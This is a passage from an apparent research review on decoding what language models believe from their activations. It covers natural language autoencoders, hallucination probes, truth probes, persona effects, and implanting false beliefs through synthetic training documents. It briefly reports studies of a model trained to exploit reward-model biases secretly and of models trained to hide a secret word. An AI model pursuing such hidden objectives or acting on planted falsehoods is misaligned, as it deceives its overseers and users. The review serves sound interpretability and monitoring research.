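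Researchers can also use an NLA to test whether a decoded state affects the output, as the operational definition of belief requires. They edit the explanation, convert both versions back into vectors, and add the difference to the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited related words to match. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts, although some lines were garbled.

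One of their case studies resembles compare-and-flag. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate feature-tracing method supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem. The NLA had evidently decoded an answer that conflicted with text in the model's context. However, the prompt had asked for that answer, and the researchers already knew which number to look for.

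### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations often contain false claims. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and used a smaller Claude model to check each claim about that text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage didn't mention.

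This pattern is particularly unhelpful for compare-and-flag. An explanation of the Marrow activation might get the topic right, a Central European composer's birthplace, but give the wrong city, which is the only part the monitor needs. The researchers recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those claims were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

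A good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the verbalizer wrote "Prague" whenever the activation encoded Trieste, the reconstructor could learn to convert "Prague" into the right vector.

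*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that suggests this is a practical problem. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B to produce implausible claims and another to produce plausible ones. The two ended training with nearly the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. Reinforcement learning also lowered the plausibility of the normal version from 21% to 7.6%.

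Training the verbalizer differently may limit the claims it invents. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train it on how well its text narrows down the range of possible activations, instead of on a single reconstructed vector. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this curbed the growth of invented claims while keeping the explanations as useful. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

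*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether NLAs can reveal latent knowledge and detect when a model silently fabricates something. Extending the method to use several layers and positions improved the results, and a set of changes that included this extension reduced false claims. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse.

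### What each reading costs

The methods that can express more also need more computation.

| Method | Input | Output | Preparation | One reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One vector | Ranked tokens | None | One output step |
| Tuned lens | One vector | Ranked tokens | Train a matrix and bias per layer | One extra matrix multiplication |
| Jacobian lens | One vector | Ranked tokens | Average derivatives over 1,000 prompts | One extra matrix multiplication |
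| Patchscopes | One vector and a prompt | Short text | None within one model | A short text per layer tried |
| Activation Oracle | One or more vectors and a question | Short answer | 10 H100 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B; 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B | One short text |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | A sequence of vectors and a question | Answer and active concepts | 72 million tokens of web text, then question-answering data | One short text |
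| Natural language autoencoder | One vector | A few short passages | For Gemma 3 27B, 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, after the initial training | About 500 tokens |

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes fairly little compute. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used prompts of only 128 tokens and ran all its fits and experiments on one to three B200 GPUs.

NLAs are at the other extreme. If a 300-token biography contained 20 claims and the monitor read one activation for each, the NLA would have to generate about 10,000 tokens, over thirty times the length of the biography. Reading several neighbouring tokens for each claim, to see which details recur, would multiply this several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

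### Whose knowledge the reading contains

A verbalizer's answer of "Trieste" may not come from the target model's memory. If the prompt mentions Trieste, the verbalizer only has to recover that text. Or the verbalizer might recover Marrow's name from the activations and then recall her birthplace from its own weights. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities.

Li and colleagues first gave the verbalizer the prompt and the question as plain text, without any activations. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions about the six kinds of fact correctly from this text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the training method that Activation Oracles extend, also scored 64% when it read the activations, and Patchscopes scored 38%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations of all its tokens. Answers based on the reconstructed text matched LIT's accuracy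 on most of the six kinds. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything the target model added to the information in the prompt.

Their second test used facts that only the target model had stored. They fine-tuned it on three versions of biographies of invented people. In the first, facts such as the country matched what one might guess from the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and the facts were made up. They also trained the verbalizer on made-up facts with at most ten options per attribute, and tested it on a target that had learned the same facts and on one that hadn't. The table gives average accuracy over six attributes.

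| Facts | Target has them | Verbalizer has them | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | yes | no | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | yes | no | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made up | yes | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Made up, few options | yes | yes | not given | 35% | 24% |
| Made up, few options | no | yes | not given | 37% | 27% |

LIT's accuracy falls to nearly zero when the facts can't be guessed from the name. Patchscopes keeps some accuracy on the shuffled facts, mostly on sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses, since Patchscopes gets many attempts and there are few possible answers. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the readings matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

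The most damaging results are in the last two rows, where the verbalizers did slightly better when the target had never learned the facts than when it had. Some of their correct answers must be guesses, because a random choice among ten options would be right 10% of the time. But a verbalizer that faithfully read the target's activations should have done clearly better when the target had learned the facts.

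Karvonen and colleagues' PersonaQA result partly answers the objection. They also used shuffled facts, and their oracle had not learned them, so the improvement from 5% to 14% probably came from the target's activations. Training on more varied data seems to help an oracle read information it doesn't have itself, but the oracle still missed most of the facts.

A fair test would keep the verbalizer and the question the same and change only what the target model has stored. For example, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to place Marrow's birth in Trieste and another to place it in Bergen, leave a third copy untrained, and use the untrained copy to build the verbalizer. A faithful verbalizer would answer "Trieste" for the first, "Bergen" for the second, and neither city for the third. The test should allow one attempt per question and compare the verbalizer's score with the score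 it gets from the text alone. Li and colleagues suggest a related test without fine-tuning, which uses questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently and checks whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

Researchers can also check individual claims from NLAs against known content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses artificial stories with slots for particular details, so researchers know exactly what each activation could contain.

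Anthropic's most striking NLA result lacks such a control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, and then trained to exploit those biases secretly. The NLA's explanations sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, even on generic prompts, although the NLA's training text never did. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that NLA training brought out the model's latent knowledge. That may well be useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the activation on a given run contained the study's name.

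Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the target's knowledge in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took models trained to hide a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models. The subtraction removes much of what both models would compute from the prompt, but it requires an otherwise similar model that lacks the fact. A monitor has no such model for ordinary facts a language model learned in its original training.

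A verbalizer that relies on its own knowledge could still catch errors by acting as a second model that checks the first, like the small readers that score another model's text. If it is a copy of the target, it will probably share the target's false beliefs, and asking the target the question again would take less compute.

### Facts that the question has not activated

None of these experiments shows a method reading an arbitrary stored fact from a run that did not activate it. The PersonaQA prompts included the person's name, which can bring many of that person's attributes into the activations during the enrichment stage, but the best oracle decoded only 35% of the answers. Fine-tuning introduced the secret words and hidden objectives and made them relevant across many conversations, which a composer's birthplace is not.

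A better verbalizer might not solve this. If the activations contain no trace of a fact, the verbalizer could produce it only from its own weights, which is the failure Li and colleagues describe. For example, the activations may contain no trace of Oasis when the question is about the Boardwalk club.

Compare-and-flag is therefore limited for now to facts that the model has begun to recall but does not output, and even for those, the available decoders are too unreliable to justify a flag on their own. To check a fact that the run hasn't activated, the monitor would have to start another run with a prompt that activates it, such as "Ilse Marrow was born in the city of". If that run produced "Trieste", the monitor could flag "Vienna" without decoding any activations.

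## Confident recall of a wrong fact

Most of the signals covered so far depend on how well recall is going, so they may miss cases where recall goes smoothly but returns a falsehood. Cheang and colleagues tested detectors on such cases.

In their Obama example, the strong association with Chicago gives the right completion for "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can give a wrong one for a prompt about his birthplace. They call the wrong answer an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination draws little on what the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston might still output that she was born in Portland.

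The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B to complete sentences giving a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and checked the answers against Wikidata. They did not test birthplaces.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output distribution shifted. If $P$ is the distribution before blocking and $Q$ the one after, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average, $M$:

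$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8, and treat every other word as a single alternative. If blocking the subject lowers the probability of "Chicago" to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.28. If the probability falls only to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.01, because the model hardly needed the subject to produce that answer.

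An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated.

Associated errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well. The earlier interventions showed that the same components matter for both. In the middle layers, the subject's vector is about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. The shorter vectors suggest that the model has learned less about those subjects.

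The vectors at the last position differ more clearly. In the early layers they all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25, as information about each person reaches that position, the similarity falls to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. It is still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, so they form a cluster that a probe can find. The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups separate, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, and 0.00 between associated errors and correct answers.

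### Detection results

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the AUCs of these probes and of three detectors that don't read activations, all for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
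| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Answer probability and popularity detect associated errors no better than guessing. The last-token probe does better, but not well enough to use for warnings. At the strictest reported threshold, it caught 43% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers. On unassociated errors, the corresponding probe caught 84% and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers.

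The researchers also tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. It declined those that had produced associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, the refusal rate for such errors rose only to 33%.

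### How an average hides the weak case

A single AUC for all errors would make the last-token probe look much better than it is on associated errors. Because the AUC compares errors with correct answers in pairs, a single detector's overall AUC is the average of its AUCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. With associated errors making up 16% of the total, this gives

$$0.16 \times 0.69 + 0.84 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89$$

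The mix depends on how well known the subjects are. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia views. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore make up 29% of the errors about popular people, and the weighted average becomes

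$$0.29 \times 0.69 + 0.71 \times 0.93 \approx 0.86$$

The share of associated errors has nearly doubled, but the average has fallen by only 0.03. Someone who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect that the probe does poorly on almost a third of the errors.

Both averages are probably too high. The 0.93 and 0.69 come from separately trained probes, but someone using a monitor doesn't know in advance which kind of error will occur. When the researchers trained probes on a mixture of the two, the AUC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The average for popular people also depends on the assumption that the probe detects unassociated errors equally well at every level of popularity. Popularity alone has an AUC of 0.87 on these errors, so part of the probe's success may come from detecting obscure names, which helps less when all the names are famous.

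The probe for associated errors would also flag many correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers about popular people, 520 would be correct and 140 would be associated errors. At the strict threshold, the probe would flag about 119 of the correct answers and about 61 of the associated errors. Leaving unassociated errors aside, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

### How much the labels build in

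The cut-off between the two kinds of error is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers fall below it. An error just under the cut-off counts as unassociated even though it depends on the subject as much as many correct answers do. A different choice of cut-off would change the counts and probably the AUCs.

The measure may also sort errors by confidence, because removing the subject can change the output a great deal when the model gives one name a high probability, but there is often less to change when the probability is spread over many names. Cheang and colleagues found that the model's output was more concentrated for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors. This makes it less surprising that answer probability detects only the unassociated errors.

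They used attention to assign the labels, and they acknowledge that this partly guarantees the similar attention patterns. They treat the results of corrupting the subject's vector and the last position's vector as independent support. The result for the subject's vector is not fully independent, because information in that vector can reach the last position only through attention. If blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the subject's vector will probably change it too.

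The labels don't explain the poor detection results so easily. They ensure that associated errors depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, but the two groups could differ in other ways that a probe could learn. With 1,000 examples of each, the last-token probe found only a weak difference. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.66 to 0.72, so the activations contain some information about which answers are wrong. This probe read only the last layer, and using other layers or more training data might improve it.

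The experiments also used only two small models, which completed short sentences about one person at a time without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped larger models recall stored facts, so associated errors may be more or less common in current assistants.

### Why ranking is easier than warning

Gekhman and colleagues' probe, by contrast, was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The results are compatible because that probe only had to compare answers to the same question.

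Suppose a probe measures only the strength of recall. If the model reads both "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama was born in Chicago", and it associates Obama more strongly with Honolulu in that context, the probe will score the correct statement higher. A monitor that is given only the answer "Chicago" can't make this comparison, and the score for "Chicago" may be as high as the scores of correct answers to other questions.

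Ranking would fail in the same way if the model had learned only the false answer, since that answer would then have the strongest association. So the chance of catching a confident error may depend on whether the model has also stored the right answer, which Cheang and colleagues' labels don't record.

### Confident errors on facts the model knows

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected errors in *HACK* on questions that the model could answer correctly. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B trivia questions, got six answers to each, and kept the questions that a model got right all six times. They then asked these questions again with different text before each question.

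Llama originally named the polar bear, correctly, as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began by asking for truthful and accurate responses. Models got 4% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the added text.

To check that the models had the right answers, the researchers steered the models' activations. They took the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers and added it to 48 attention heads. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had got wrong all six times. Steering supplies no new facts, so the gap supports dividing the questions into known and unknown.

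The study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew still counted as certain. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its certainty a worse guide to whether it is right. About 20% of the original Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

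These confident errors don't seem to be random. On one of the question sets, the confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for equally sized random samples of errors. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found that methods that decline to answer when the model is uncertain missed a substantial share of these errors. Of these methods, comparing several sampled answers worked worst.

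In *HACK*, linear probes did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general, while certainty-based methods did much worse. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved its results on them. Two models shared only 9% to 16% of their errors on questions they both knew the answers to. A probe on the answering model's own activations may therefore be more useful on these questions than on ones that most models find hard.

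These results look more encouraging for activation monitors than Cheang and colleagues' results do, but they leave out the hardest case, a false fact that the model has stored. Such a fact would show up in questions that a model always got wrong, which Simhi and colleagues excluded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that a reworded question corrects from errors that recur under any wording. Rewording the question can expose an answer like "Arctic fox" without reading any activations, but not a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

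Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how well probes detect errors that a model repeats. He asked three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters questions about company filings and called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On one question set, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Probes distinguished these wrong answers from the correct confident ones with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single output signal.

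*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a probe should also beat several output signals combined. Wang's probes did so by 0.11 to 0.16. However, in a pilot test, a probe on a network with random weights reached 0.625 using only surface features of the text, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for his results. The models were also given the filings, and many of their errors were calculation mistakes. The study is therefore better evidence about confident errors in general than about false recall.

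### Removing a misleading clue

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a question that triggers a wrong association. In their example, a model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. A likely reason is that it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

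The method measures how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer, $y_c$, to the alternative, $y_a$. It then replaces the embeddings of one keyword, $k$, with an average embedding and measures the change:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x), \qquad u_k = m(x) - m(x \setminus k)$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length-adjusted log-probability, and $x \setminus k$ is the prompt with the keyword neutralised. Both right and wrong answers can depend heavily on one keyword, so a large $u_k$ is not enough to identify an error. The method therefore removes an influential keyword and retests the remaining ones.

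If the model wrongly chose Clapton because of "Warner Bros. Records", removing that phrase leaves the All-Stars clue, which shifts the model towards Stewart. If the model had correctly chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, removing that clue would leave neither answer clearly favoured. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.91 on questions about scientists that a separate test had shown Llama 3.1 8B had the knowledge to answer. Three detectors that read activations scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and semantic entropy scored 0.52. The new detector's AUC fell to 0.79 on the full set, which includes questions the model may not have the knowledge to answer. After training only on scientists, the detector scored 0.93 on athletes, musicians and buildings.

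Tong and colleagues also tested whether frequent exposure creates these associations. They continued training three models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared a fact, but the training data linked it to one of them more often. The larger this imbalance, the more the shared fact shifted the models' preference towards the person it appeared with more often. This supports the idea behind the Chicago example, that a frequent association can determine a model's answer when it shouldn't.

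The detector requires many extra runs of the model and an alternative answer to compare with the model's own. It is best suited to questions with several clues, whereas a prompt like "Barack Obama was born in the city of" has little to remove apart from his name and the relation.

Tong and colleagues expect their method to work best when a clue misleads a model that has the right knowledge, and they recommend outside evidence when the model has learned something false. Their results don't fit this division neatly. The detector's highest score, 0.95, was on TriviaQA, where they attributed 48% of the errors to wrong knowledge and only 11% to misleading context. The score may be high partly because the detector has an alternative answer to compare, which an ordinary monitor lacks.

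Outside evidence worked very well on the questions about scientists. After the model answered, the researchers gave the scientists' full profiles to MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, and had it compare the two candidates. This method reached an AUC of 0.99 on the full set, including the questions that the answering model may not have known enough to get right.

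## Whether a truth probe reads what the model believes

A truth probe learns from complete statements, whereas most of the probes described so far learn to predict whether the model's own answer is right. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The sun orbits the earth", record the activations at the last token, and fit a linear probe that separates the true sentences from the false ones. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and a sentence scores higher the further its activation vector lies along that direction.

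This direction could separate the true training sentences from the false ones without measuring what the model believes, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. If it does measure belief, a monitor could use it to check whether the model represents each claim in an answer as true.

### Two ways to find a truth direction

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without any labels. It uses pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" ($x^+$) and "The earth is not flat" ($x^-$). A probe $p$ gives each statement a number between 0 and 1. If these numbers are probabilities of being true, each pair should add up to 1. CCS therefore adjusts the probe to reduce

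$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(1 - p(x_i^+) - p(x_i^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

over $n$ pairs. The first term penalises pairs whose scores don't add up to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution of scoring every statement 0.5. For scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.16. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 cut the second term to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme scores however uncertain the model is. At best, CCS can show which claims a model accepts, but not how confident it is in them.

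A probe could also reach zero loss just by detecting the word "not". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues rescaled the activations of the positive and negated statements separately, so that both groups had the same average and spread. Their probes were often over 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers about whether a statement was true. On GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as current assistants, accuracy was just 62.1%.

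A follow-up, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, confirmed that CCS finds a property shared across datasets. But many probes with perpendicular directions also had low loss and high accuracy, so the loss doesn't identify any one of them as the model's belief. Random probes also scored above 50% accuracy, so 50% is a misleading baseline.

Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled statements in their 2023 work on the geometry of truth. They used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, a method Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later applied to questions. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others, and they generalised better in larger models. They also got the model to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activations. Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent the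 truth of factual statements linearly.

### Negation and other properties that resemble truth

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B to test CCS and a supervised method designed by Azaria and Mitchell. The supervised probes were small neural networks trained on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, companies and chemical elements. They generally did well on a subject left out of their training data.

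When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six probes did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

Below-chance accuracy on negated statements suggests that the probes had consistently picked up on something other than truth. For example, a probe might respond to the familiar combination of "earth", "orbit" and "sun" and ignore "doesn't". It would then score "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, and it would get most negated statements wrong.

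CCS failed differently. The linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, close to the minimum, but were only 53% to 56% accurate. At two of the three model layers tested, probes with a hidden layer learned to distinguish positive from negated statements, the shortcut that the rescaling should have prevented.

Levinstein and Herrmann also made a more general argument about supervised probes, which have to be trained on statements that people are sure are true or false. The true ones are usually also widely believed and found in textbooks, so a probe that detected either of these properties would score just as well as one that detected truth. Such a probe could mistake popular misconceptions or errors in reference works for truths, and these are the cases where a monitor would be most useful.

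CCS is trained without labels, but it has the same problem. Suppose a probe gives $x^+$ the probability that it is both true and widely believed, and gives $x^-$ the probability that $x^+$ is false or not widely believed. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term can't distinguish this probe from one that measures truth alone.

Probes' trouble with negation depends partly on the model. Researchers later found that only some models have a consistent truth direction and that it is stronger in more capable models, especially for negated statements. But even a probe that handles negation correctly could be measuring what most people believe rather than what the model believes.

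### What would justify calling a reading a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to be called a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on matters the model could have learned about. Coherence means they fit together logically, so a statement and its negation don't both count as true. Uniformity means the same method of reading works across subjects. Use means the model draws on the state when it produces its output, which is also the second half of the operational definition of belief.

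Accuracy is the easiest condition to test, but it provides the weakest evidence of belief. Some of the accuracy that probes gain over direct questions comes from cases where the model is unsure. In many comparisons, probes did better because their scores were better calibrated in those cases, rather than because they found more answers that were both confident and correct. Negation is the standard test of coherence, and the negation results above are mixed.

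Truth probes often fail the uniformity condition. A probe trained on factual statements may not detect sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, and a probe trained on sycophancy may not detect factual errors. But training on all the kinds of truth together produces a direction that works for all of them. Models therefore seem to have both general and specialised truth directions, and a probe trained on one kind of truth may pick up a mixture of both.

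Haller and colleagues (2025) found that how well a model's activations separate true statements from false ones depends on how closely the statements resemble its training text. This is a problem for a monitor because the probe's score could fall when the model states an ordinary fact in an unusual way, even though its knowledge of the fact is the same.

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026) argue that linear probes on a single layer learn surface patterns in the words. Their classifier uses only the changes in activations from layer to layer, not the activations themselves. It outperformed conventional probes on commonsense reasoning, question answering and toxicity detection. It may detect errors more robustly, whether or not these changes amount to a belief.

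A probe can also score above chance by detecting where a question came from. In an informal 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an independent researcher trained a probe that reached an AUC of 0.663 on questions from several datasets. Within a single dataset it did worse than chance, because it had learned to identify the dataset.

A probe can get a respectable score just by telling an easy dataset from a hard one. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions in one dataset correctly and 40% in another of the same size. A probe that gives every question in the harder dataset one high warning score and every question in the easier dataset one low score has an AUC of about 0.71 across the two, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either.

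The same researcher's main probe did much better, scoring above 0.89 on each of four question sets after training on the other three. However, its direction was almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.12) to one trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. This is one person's work on one model, but it fits the evidence that probes for recall and probes for misconceptions can measure different things.

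### Whether the answer depends on the truth direction

Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that a model uses what the probe reads, at least when it judges a statement that someone gives it. Recalling a fact may work differently. According to The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses separate, unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If that is common, a probe trained on true and false statements could read the mechanism that checks claims, while the model's answer comes from the mechanism that recalls facts.

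Role-play provides another test, because a model playing Aristotle will assert that the sun orbits the earth. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to models playing historical figures. According to the forum version of the paper, they compared falsehoods that people of the period believed with falsehoods on the same topics that those people did not believe. Both kinds are false, so any difference in their scores should come from the persona. The probes gave less negative scores to the falsehoods people had believed, so playing a persona does affect the reading.

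In a preliminary forum post from November, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether this change in the reading causes the change in the answer. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Their truth-probe readings also moved towards "true".

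Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave it at about 57%. A second probe, at the position where the model generates its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

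This is a clear case of decodable information that the model seems hardly to use. Most of the persona's influence on the answer must have taken another route, which could include a second copy of the truth information that the linear probes missed. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism.

The findings also fit an older explanation of truth directions. Training text comes from many groups of writers, some more reliable than others, and a model may learn to represent which kind of writer it is imitating. A truth probe would then partly measure the imitated writer's reliability or outlook. This may matter less on ordinary factual questions, where the model isn't playing a character, but either the probe's reading or the model's answer may change without the other.

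### Facts implanted by training

A weakness of these tests is that nobody knows independently what the model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by deliberately giving models false beliefs. For example, they taught Llama 3.3 70B that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

Researchers compared several ways of implanting a falsehood in a model. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The most effective was further training on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. A third method, which edits the weights associated with single facts, mostly failed to produce a consistent belief.

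Both the prompt and the documents changed what the models did as well as what they said. For example, when asked to write code for a smart oven, they used 450°F. The researchers challenged the models by telling them to answer from common sense and first principles, or by having another model argue against the falsehood over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on documents usually defended it, except for blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

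The researchers then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They counted a falsehood as implanted if the probe scored it as true and the real fact as false. By this measure, both methods implanted most of the falsehoods, but not the most blatant ones. The probe therefore gave similar readings for a claim the model would maintain under pressure and one it would drop.

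The probe's reading doesn't show how firmly the model holds the claim or whether it would still accept the claim in a different context, even if the model did accept it while the prompt was present and the probe measured this correctly. Both are part of what a user wants to know when deciding whether to trust an answer.

The document-trained models are an example of stored falsehoods that a belief monitor can't catch. The models behaved as if cakes bake at 450°F, and the probe classified that statement as true. The probe therefore apparently detected what the models believed, but a monitor relying on it would approve the answer "450°F".

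Slocum and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, which included every false event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated earlier.

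The probes may have succeeded by detecting traces of how the model learned those claims rather than secret disbelief in them. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how "normal" a text is. The artificial documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Falsehoods learned from ordinary sources might not leave such traces.

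### Models whose hidden beliefs have been checked

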